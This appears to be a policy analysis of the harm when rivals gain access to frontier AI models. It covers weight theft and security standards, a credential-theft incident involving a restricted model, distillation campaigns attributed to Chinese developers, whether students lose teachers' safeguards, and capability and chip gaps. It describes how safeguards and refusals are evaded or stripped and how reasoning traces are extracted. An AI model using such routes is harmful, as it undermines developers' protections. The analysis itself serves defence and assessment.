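In 2024, RAND judged that defending an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers was infeasible. It thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and put in place, and recommended starting soon.

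Anthropic protects its stronger models under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. According to the company's February 2026 report, the standard covers most attackers who are not states, including cybercriminals, activists and corporate spies. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with similar resources or state backing. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, so ASL-3 appears to fall somewhat short of that level.

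The February report lists ten controls. One requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and another makes staff with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. A third limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which works because the weights file is so large. Copying 2 terabytes takes about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At a hundredth of that speed it takes more than 18 days, which gives the company more time to notice.

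ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second report, found that the appendix on weight security still excluded from its scope sophisticated insiders and states with new methods of attack. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer could currently stop them. The appendix listed the same kinds of controls, and Anthropic redacted the caveats on all six that have them.

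According to the appendix, theft may also become harder to prevent, because Anthropic keeps adding data centres from providers whose security varies and attackers' abilities may improve faster than its defences. The company also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes other routes to its models. If stricter identity checks and defences against copying make a hosted model harder to misuse, a capable rival has more reason to steal the weights. An assessor who credits a company with blocking fraudulent accounts should therefore consider whether some of the blocked rivals would turn to theft.

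thezvi objected to the exclusion of states and thought it would be extremely bad if a thief took Model 2. The company's own recommendations support part of this criticism. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's level 4 once models can replace the scarce experts needed for new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level alone. For the weapons threshold it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and for the research threshold it plans ambitious security research projects.

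Other companies have set security targets without claiming to stop the strongest attackers. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommended security at about RAND's level 2 for models that give significant help with weapons or hacking, and level 4 for those that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed the controls a high-risk model needs but did not tie them to a RAND level.

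### Whether cloud companies count as attackers

Anthropic runs its models partly in data centres owned by Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop AI. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online forum post, argued that a team at Google or Amazon could obtain the weights if the company's executives approved, although Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage. In a postscript written when Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia, the author guessed that many less capable attackers could now reach the weights too. The author did not think the arrangement was especially reckless and objected mainly that Anthropic's practice did not match its policy.

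Anthropic staff disagreed, saying that the company applied the same protections in its partners' data centres and that a May 2025 policy update had made clear that the scenario in the post was out of scope. Whether the promise covers that scenario depends largely on who counts as an insider. If the term includes a cloud company's executives, who could request access to the machines, then Anthropic has excluded them, but if it means only Anthropic's own workers, those executives are outside competitors and the promise applies to them. The definition in the February 2026 report does not settle which meaning is correct.

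A theft by one of these companies would probably add less harm than one would expect from the company's resources. It has enough chips to run a stolen model widely, but it also has strong models of its own or easy access to those of other developers. It would risk prosecution and a large part of its business for a modest gain in ability. The harm would be greater if the stolen model were far ahead of the models it could already use, or if the weights leaked again from the company that stole them.

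### What the public record shows about theft

Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025. RAND counted two leaks, one of a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and one of a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Both leaks became public, so we can learn little from them about what a hostile state would do with a secret copy.

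The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no state has stolen a model, because the thief would try to hide the theft and the victim might not notice or announce it. The lack of cases is somewhat better evidence that no thief has yet used stolen weights in a way that attracted public attention.

### Stolen credentials and the Mythos Preview incident

Credentials are the passwords and keys that identify a customer or employee to the developer's systems. A rival that steals them does not need its own chips, because the developer's machines run the model. In the short term, a small group that could not run the model itself would therefore find credentials more useful than weights.

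| | Stolen weights | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The thief must find them | The developer supplies them |
| Filters and logs | None | The developer's, unless the account is exempt |
| Further training | Whatever the thief can manage | Only what the developer offers |
| Later versions | No | Possibly, while the access lasts |
| End of access | Never | When the developer notices |
| What the rival keeps | The whole model | The answers it has collected |

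According to ai.rud.is, in April 2026 contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an access key. The key worked for several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. The contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. It reported that nobody had accessed weights or exposed customer data.

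Press accounts from the same month probably describe the same incident, though the details differ. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, described a group that included a contractor and had worked out where to find the model, partly from information leaked in an earlier breach. The group had reportedly used the model continuously, but not for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* put the first access on the day Anthropic announced its programme for the model's restricted use. Anthropic said at the time that it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

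The response took only ninety minutes, but detection took far longer, and the key had by then worked for around 340 hours. In that time a hostile group could have searched important software for weaknesses, and it would have kept whatever it found. An assessor should estimate the harm from stolen credentials over the whole period before the developer notices, and add the harm from later use of anything the rival saved.

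The contractors also appear to have avoided some of the usual filters, since thezvi described their conversations with the model as unrestricted. But they were using Anthropic's machines, so the company had logs to review. It concluded that the risk of help with biological weapons was low. thezvi agreed, but worried more that someone had collected the model's answers to train another model, which Anthropic could not undo by cancelling the key.

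## What a rival gains by copying a model through its outputs

A rival that can only query a model may still distil it by training its own model on the replies. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the rival's model the student. The added harm depends on how good the student becomes and how good it would have been without the teacher.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The rival usually works through these steps:

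1. It writes or gathers questions (prompts) about the work it wants the student to learn.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any of the teacher's reasoning it can get.
3. It throws out bad replies. If the task was to write a program, it can run the program and see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved text one token at a time, so that the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. This is called supervised fine-tuning.
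5. It continues with reinforcement learning. The student attempts tasks itself, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful approaches more likely.
6. It tests the student on tasks that were not in the training material.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Lambert says a typical fine-tuning set has around a million prompts and thinks that finding good ones is often the hardest part. The teacher can also help with the other steps, such as cleaning up data or scoring the student's attempts.

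### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

Current models write out their working before they answer, in text called a reasoning trace. Developers often hide the trace or show customers only a summary. Suppose a program crashes on the last day of some months. The teacher's final answer may be a single corrected line of code. Its trace might show that it checked the time zone, ruled that out, tried 31 January and found that the program was trying to use the date 31 February. Training on the trace shows a student how to look for a fault, as well as the one repair it would learn from the corrected line.

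*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's measurements, a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. A student trained on summaries of those traces scored 71.8%. Training on the full traces instead of the summaries therefore cut failures by about 30%.

OpenAI found a similar advantage in coding and defensive security work, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). Student models trained on exact reasoning traces still did better than those trained on summaries after a light round of reinforcement learning.

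Both experiments compare one kind of teacher data with another. They are good evidence that hiding traces makes copying less effective, but they don't measure how well the student would have done without a teacher.

### What limits the student

Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) names two limits on the student model: how many outputs the rival can obtain and how much computing power it has for training. The student's ability before fine-tuning also matters. Fine-tuning adjusts a model that the rival has already trained on a huge amount of text, and if that model is weak, it may learn the style of an expert proof without being able to tell whether the proof is right.

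More data from a better teacher model does not always help the student. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 post in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert noted that training on a particular teacher's outputs sometimes makes the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Teams that publish their training methods have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and a smaller model often works better.

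Distillation eases a rival's shortage of chips only in generating training examples, because the teacher's developer supplies the chips for that stage. Lambert thought getting into a banned service was far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. But the rival still needs its own chips to train the student, especially for reinforcement learning, where most of the computing goes into the student's own attempts and another model's attempts can't replace them.

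A distiller does have one advantage over a thief who copies the weights, because it can return whenever the developer improves the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax was still collecting answers from one Anthropic model when Anthropic released a new one. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model.

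### What Anthropic counted

According to that February report, three Chinese developers ran distillation campaigns against Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges (an exchange is one request and its reply). MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek over 150,000, which is less than 1% of the total.

Anthropic itself counted the requests and attributed them to the three companies. It relied on technical records of the traffic, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other companies confirmed part of what it saw. This is fairly strong evidence about who sent the requests, but Anthropic's account doesn't measure how much any of the three companies' models improved.

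On 10 June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators, Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic said that people linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported that Anthropic also argued in the letter that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner, but we can't tell how much sooner from the number of exchanges.

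Anthropic reported higher counts in its September threat report. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. It counted 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the February figure. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together.

Not every exchange becomes a training example, also. Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering, including work on its own training systems. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of those answers for training.

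OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning to early July 2026. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

### What the US government added

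In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese firms of illicit distillation, going further than Anthropic and OpenAI had. The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleged that the firms had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. The agencies said that the firms had saved significant time and money, though the executive summary does not give a figure for either.

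The word "core" was based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is better evidence of how much the firms wanted the data than of how much it helped them, because a company may collect a lot of cheap data and use little of it.

Some details in the advisory also need checking. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. The agencies may have the dates wrong or may have merged several campaigns.

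The advisory also claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Lambert thought that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, given the dates. Fable 5 was public by 10 June, when the software developer Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's description of its safeguards. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). In those five weeks, Moonshot could have added some late training data but not built a large model around it. Anthropic also mentioned only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. The agencies may have evidence they can't publish, but this claim looks doubtful on the public record.

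In November, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees found that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Their findings drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

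The committees cited the September advisory, so their finding does not independently confirm it. They also took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the software company Anysphere. These companies use Chinese models, so they can explain why customers choose those models, but they cannot tell how much of a model's ability came from Claude.

Evidence from China itself is a more useful check on the American accounts. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output for training. It is therefore hard to dismiss the practice as something Americans made up, although the documents alone don't show how much it contributed to the Chinese models.

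### Harvested tokens compared with a training set

Lambert compared the February figures with the training data for Olmo 3, an open model he helped build. Its fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens, and he thought a set ten times as large would be reasonable. He guessed that each exchange with Claude produced 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table shows how many tokens the exchanges Anthropic counted would have produced at that rate.

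| Developer and period | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Compared with the Olmo 3 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, to February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.1–0.2 times |
| Moonshot, to February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 2–4 times |
| MiniMax, to February 2026 | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 7–16 times |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 75–190 times |

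On these figures, MiniMax had enough material for a large fine-tuning set and DeepSeek had enough for an experiment. Interconnects called the likely effect on DeepSeek's next model negligible, but that was before Anthropic reported 12.1 million exchanges for July, which would come to 120–300 billion tokens at the same rate.

Alibaba's total of 151 million exchanges is far larger than a normal fine-tuning set, so it probably overstates the useful material. A long programming task may take dozens of exchanges, each of which can repeat much of the earlier text. If a typical task took 50, the total would cover about 3 million tasks. Alibaba would also have thrown out poor replies.

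The harvest looks smaller when compared with all of a model's training data. If a developer first trained a model on 10 trillion tokens of general text, the 160 to 410 billion tokens that Moonshot and MiniMax collected by February would equal only 2% to 4% of that. They could still matter more than this share suggests, because developers choose fine-tuning examples to teach particular skills. We can use token counts to judge whether a rival had enough material to make a difference, but not to measure how big the difference was.

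### Whether Anthropic has stopped most of it

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. The company measured this itself. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted.

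The estimate can't include campaigns that Anthropic has failed to notice, and it doesn't measure what the remaining data could teach a student. If the same reduction applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges over three months, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain, which is still more than the roughly one million prompts in a typical fine-tuning set. Summaries of the reasoning are useful too, as the student that scored 71.8% shows. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that further reinforcement learning can undo some defences that look effective straight after distillation.

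One reason to think Anthropic's effort is serious is that, according to 许, the company turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers and gave up meaningful revenue. But Anthropic also warned that distillers would move to less protected models unless other developers acted as well. OpenAI has since reported progress. In an internal test, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei.

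### How much of the progress came from copying

To measure properly what a rival gains, a developer would train two copies of the same starting model. One would learn from the harvested answers and the other from the best material the developer could get without them, such as examples written by experts or generated by open-weight models. Both would then go through the same reinforcement learning before the final test.

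The timing of that test could change the answer. Suppose the first student scores 70% after fine-tuning and the second scores 60%, but reinforcement learning then raises them to 80% and 77%. Testing right after fine-tuning would show a ten-point gain from copying, although copying added only three points to the finished model.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and that a teacher model's examples mainly give the student model a start. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model described a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, with no example traces. That version worked, though it was less efficient and somewhat odd. Beren adds that China has plenty of experts who could write examples, as American developers already pay people to do, and suspects that Chinese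 companies prefer to copy because it is cheaper.

In Interconnects, Lambert likewise doubted that distillation was crucial to these companies' results, or that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months. He has since argued that it is becoming less important as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, in the newsletter Interconnected, predicted that losing access would set some companies back temporarily, and that independent laboratories would suffer more than large technology firms. Yet by Anthropic's count, the largest campaign belonged to Alibaba, a large technology firm. Alibaba may have used distillation as a shortcut that it could have done without.

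Anthropic disagrees. In February it wrote that the rapid advances of the companies it accused depended "in significant part" on American models. In September it wrote that its own research had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called distillation a strategic vulnerability for the United States and expected it to help China follow even faster.

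The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Beren accepts that reinforcement learning needs some initial success to build on, and Lambert thinks distillation is probably very useful when a model enters a new field where American developers are far ahead. He gives the example of CritPt, a test of research-level physics. If the student model never solves a problem, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward, but a few thousand good examples can get the student started. In a field where the student already does well, the same examples may add almost nothing.

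An assessor should estimate the gain separately for each dangerous skill, because copying might barely change a rival's average test score but still help it get its first useful results in one narrow field sooner. The time saved depends partly on how far behind the rival is overall.

The people in this dispute also have a stake in it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports US restrictions on selling them chips. It argues that people who don't know about the copying would wrongly take those companies' progress as a sign that the restrictions had failed. On the other side, Beren's employer, Zyphra, distils from other companies' models, and Lambert builds open models using the same general method.

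A commentary from Fudan University in China argued that the United States had used the issue to unite its legislative and executive branches behind a common agenda. A possible political motive is a reason to want evidence from someone other than the accusers, though it wouldn't make the traffic counts false. The accused companies have the best evidence in their own training records.

### Whether Zhipu copied hacking skills

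The most worrying individual claim is about Zhipu. Anthropic says that before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu turned public records of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises. It then collected solutions from another American developer's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Zhipu had tried Fable first, but gave up after Fable's cyber safeguards made the attempts less productive.

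Zhipu's newest open-weight model is good at hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee cited an American developer's finding that it could build complete, working attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests AI models, called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work released so far.

These facts make it plausible that copying helped, because Zhipu targeted the skill before releasing a model that had it, but they don't establish how much. A computer can check the answers to hacking exercises, so Zhipu could also have used them for reinforcement learning without another model's solutions. Comparing the model with a version trained on the same exercises but without the American model's solutions would give much stronger evidence.

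The episode also shows that a teacher model's safeguards can protect against copying as well as direct misuse. Fable's safeguards kept Zhipu from getting what it wanted from Fable, but the world benefited less because Zhipu found another teacher.

### Whether the student loses the teacher's safeguards

Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. By September it said flatly that the safeguards do not transfer. This is true almost by definition of filters, account checks and monitoring, because they are not part of the answers a distiller collects.

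It is less clear whether refusals carry over, because a student can learn them from examples. If a rival asked the teacher dangerous questions and kept the refusals in its training data, the student would probably learn to refuse some of those questions. A rival that collects mostly programming tasks will get few such examples, and one that wants a model without restrictions can delete them. Much of this behaviour will therefore probably be lost, but that is an inference from how the training works.

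A tester can find out whether the student will help with dangerous requests only by sending it some, rewording those it refuses and recording how often it helps. The result would mostly reflect the safety training that the student's own developer had chosen to do. DeepSeek, for example, pays attention to what its models avoid. Anthropic found it collecting answers that steered away from politically sensitive subjects, probably for training. A developer that can teach a model to avoid questions about dissidents can also teach it to avoid those about pathogens.

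Anthropic also reported that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, blocking dangerous questions won't fully prevent a rival from copying dangerous abilities, because general reasoning carries over. The threat report gives no scores for this experiment, which concerns the distilled model's abilities and not its refusals.

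A student model's poor safeguards aren't necessarily a harm caused by copying. If the rival had trained the same model without a teacher, that model would have lacked Claude's safeguards too. Copying makes the rival's model more capable, or capable sooner, but its safeguards would have depended on the rival either way.

If the student's weights are public, its refusals are as easy to remove as those of any other open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee put the cost of removing them from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of computing. A criminal group that could afford the chips to run the model could probably afford that too.

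## How soon the rival would have the capability anyway

Most of the harm from access occurs before the rival would have had an equal model anyway. Suppose a rival's hacking does an expected $20 million of damage a month with its current models and $50 million with a stolen one. If the rival needs eight months to build or download an equal model, the theft adds $30 million a month until then, or $240 million in total. If it needs only four months, the theft adds $120 million. The total is also about $120 million if the rival's own models improve steadily over the eight months, because the monthly difference then shrinks from $30 million to nothing.

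The time a rival saves is measured from when it gains access, which may be long after the model's release. If the rival releases equally capable models eight months after the developer does, stealing a model five months after its release saves only three months, while stealing it three months before release saves eleven.

A state with its own AI laboratory would have the capability anyway once the laboratory has an equally good model, which may be secret. A criminal group would have to wait for an equally good open-weight model that it can run, and some open-weight models are very large. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to scaling01. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, more than the hypothetical model that needed 24 chips to run one copy. Publishing such a model may therefore help a state or a company well before it helps a small group.

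### Measuring the lag by matching scores

Researchers usually measure a rival's lag by finding when the best models anywhere (the frontier) had the scores that the rival's model has now. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many standard tests (benchmarks) into one index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the frontier was no better. The lag is the time between the two dates.

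Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April 2026, makes a convenient example.

| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |

GPT-5 held the top score until Gemini 3 Pro overtook it on 18 November. K2.6 scores above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, so 17 November was the last day when the best available model scored no higher than K2.6. K2.6 came out 154 days later, a lag of about five months.

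Measured from the release of GPT-5, the model it had matched, K2.6 was 256 days behind, or more than eight months. Another way to measure the lag is to convert the difference in scores into time. K2.6 was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives a lag of about five months. Three days after K2.6's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the same calculation then gave more than six and a half months. Two published lags may therefore differ only because they were calculated differently.

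The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, so the model could have been level with GPT-5 or with the frontier. To allow for this, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This generous rule gave an average lag of four months for open-weight models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score outright.

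### The latest estimates

Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models since 2023 and found an average gap of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This often-repeated figure averages several years, so it is poor evidence about the gap today. For open-weight models, Epoch found an average gap of three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025, and a slightly larger one of four months in early 2026.

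The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a larger gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, putting the model about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* adds that it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed by then.

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July made some people think the gap had almost closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that China had caught up. On overall scores, K3 trailed only Fable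 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had been public for about five weeks, so someone who looked only at released models could reasonably say that the lag was only weeks.

In tests of hacking ability, however, Kimi K3 was significantly below the most recent frontier models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six.

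Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the model had reached the level of an American model within 93 days. That figure measures the lag behind the frontier only if the American model was the best at the time. K3.1 Pro still trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index.

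Other recent figures are higher. The writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, a November essay in Freedom Frequency. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and American action against distillation.

For general ability, a lag of four to nine months seems a reasonable estimate for the best Chinese models at the end of 2026. An assessor should use the whole range rather than just the old average of seven months, because the harm with a nine-month lag could be more than twice the harm with a four-month lag.

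The lag can differ for a particular dangerous skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had earlier put open models four to seven months behind in this area, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The later finding about Zhipu's open-weight model fits that estimate. By November, it built working attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, so the lag on that skill was about seven months or less.

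### Why the measured lag may be wrong

Developers can make a model look better on benchmarks than it is in use, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch found evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Developers can also choose which results to publish. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot selected, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01. thezvi noted that Moonshot ran all of K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, typically using far more tokens than similar tests of the American models.

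Leaving out unreleased models has the same effect. Epoch's index includes only models with enough public results, and leading companies keep some of their best models private. Three months before K3 appeared, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations. If Mythos Preview was the better model overall, K3 was at least three months behind the frontier, though only weeks behind the models on general sale.

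A pause in releases can distort the measure further. If American companies stop releasing models but keep improving them privately, Chinese models will catch up with the last public ones and the measured lag will fall towards zero. But a rival that steals an unreleased model gains that model's full lead over its own. To judge the harm from such a theft, an assessor has to add to the measured lag how far the company's private models are ahead of its public ones, which probably only the company knows.

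Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, shortens a rival's lag, though by how much is disputed. Past catch-up may therefore overstate the rival's ability to build models independently, and the lag could grow if developers block more distillation. If a state steals weights but could have kept distilling from public models, the estimate of its progress without the theft should include that distillation. If distillation is itself the access being judged, the assessor must estimate how fast the rival would have progressed without it.

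How much ability a month of lag represents depends on how fast models are improving. A six-month lag equals 7 index points at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, but only 3 at the 6 points a year that Epoch measured for models without step-by-step reasoning. thezvi made a similar point about K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but at a time when each month brought more progress.

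Pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions, is harder to game by tuning for particular tests. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a month after OpenAI published its own. Similar figures from Chinese developers would help, especially as thezvi thought K3 was further behind in pretraining than in the later stages. But pretraining loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, so it could not replace tests of dangerous skills.

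### How large the gap in chips is

Whether the lag will grow or shrink depends partly on chips. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

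Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on the buildings at Huawei's Horinger site, and worked out how much power the computers inside could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips the buildings held. They estimated that the site had about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 36,000 and 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to 141,000 by early 2028, and Cottier and Bye expected the site to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least then.

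A comparison of two sites doesn't measure the whole national gap. Wang put America's total computing capacity at roughly seven times China's, half the 14-fold difference between the sites. The gap in chip production is wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese companies also use foreign chips, so Huawei's output understates the computing power they have.

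National totals also don't show how each country divides its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cited this division as a reason for its forecast that China would be only three to six months behind despite having a fifth of the computing power. A Chinese company that gets a large share of its country's chips may be closer to its American competitors than the national ratio suggests.

A single site like Horinger is already big enough to train a strong model. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch puts Horinger's peak speed at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If training used 40% of that, the site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days, or about 36 days with a more precise number format that runs at half the speed.

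Some people saw this as bad news for plans to control AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. A commenter pointed out that Kaplan's figure covered most of the models but not necessarily the largest, such as Mythos and Fable. A developer also needs chips for experiments before the final training run and for serving customers. A rival with worse methods would need more than 10²⁶ operations to build an equally good model.

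### How much better algorithms help a rival

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. According to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also credited better algorithms with a large part of the gains, because they let a model do more with the same computing power or less. If so, a rival with few chips can catch up once it learns the methods.

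Researchers disagree about how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that it falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a 16- to 60-fold annual fall by tracking the models that reached each level with the least computing. It contrasted this with an older estimate of threefold a year, which covered only pretraining from 2012 to 2023.

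The table shows how long a rival would have to wait before it could train a model as good as today's best, assuming its chip supply stays the same and it learns every new method immediately.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Wait with a seventh of the leader's computing | Wait with a fourteenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 21 months | 29 months |
| 6 times | 13 months | 18 months |
| 16 times | 8 months | 11 months |
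| 60 times | 6 months | 8 months |

The observed lag of four to nine months fits the faster rates best. It could also fit a slower rate if the leading Chinese companies have more than a seventh of their competitors' computing power, or if copying has saved them some of the work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives DeepSeek as an example of a company that came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the computing power for training.

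A rival will not benefit fully from every method it learns. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A rival limited to small runs might learn the technique and still gain almost nothing from it.

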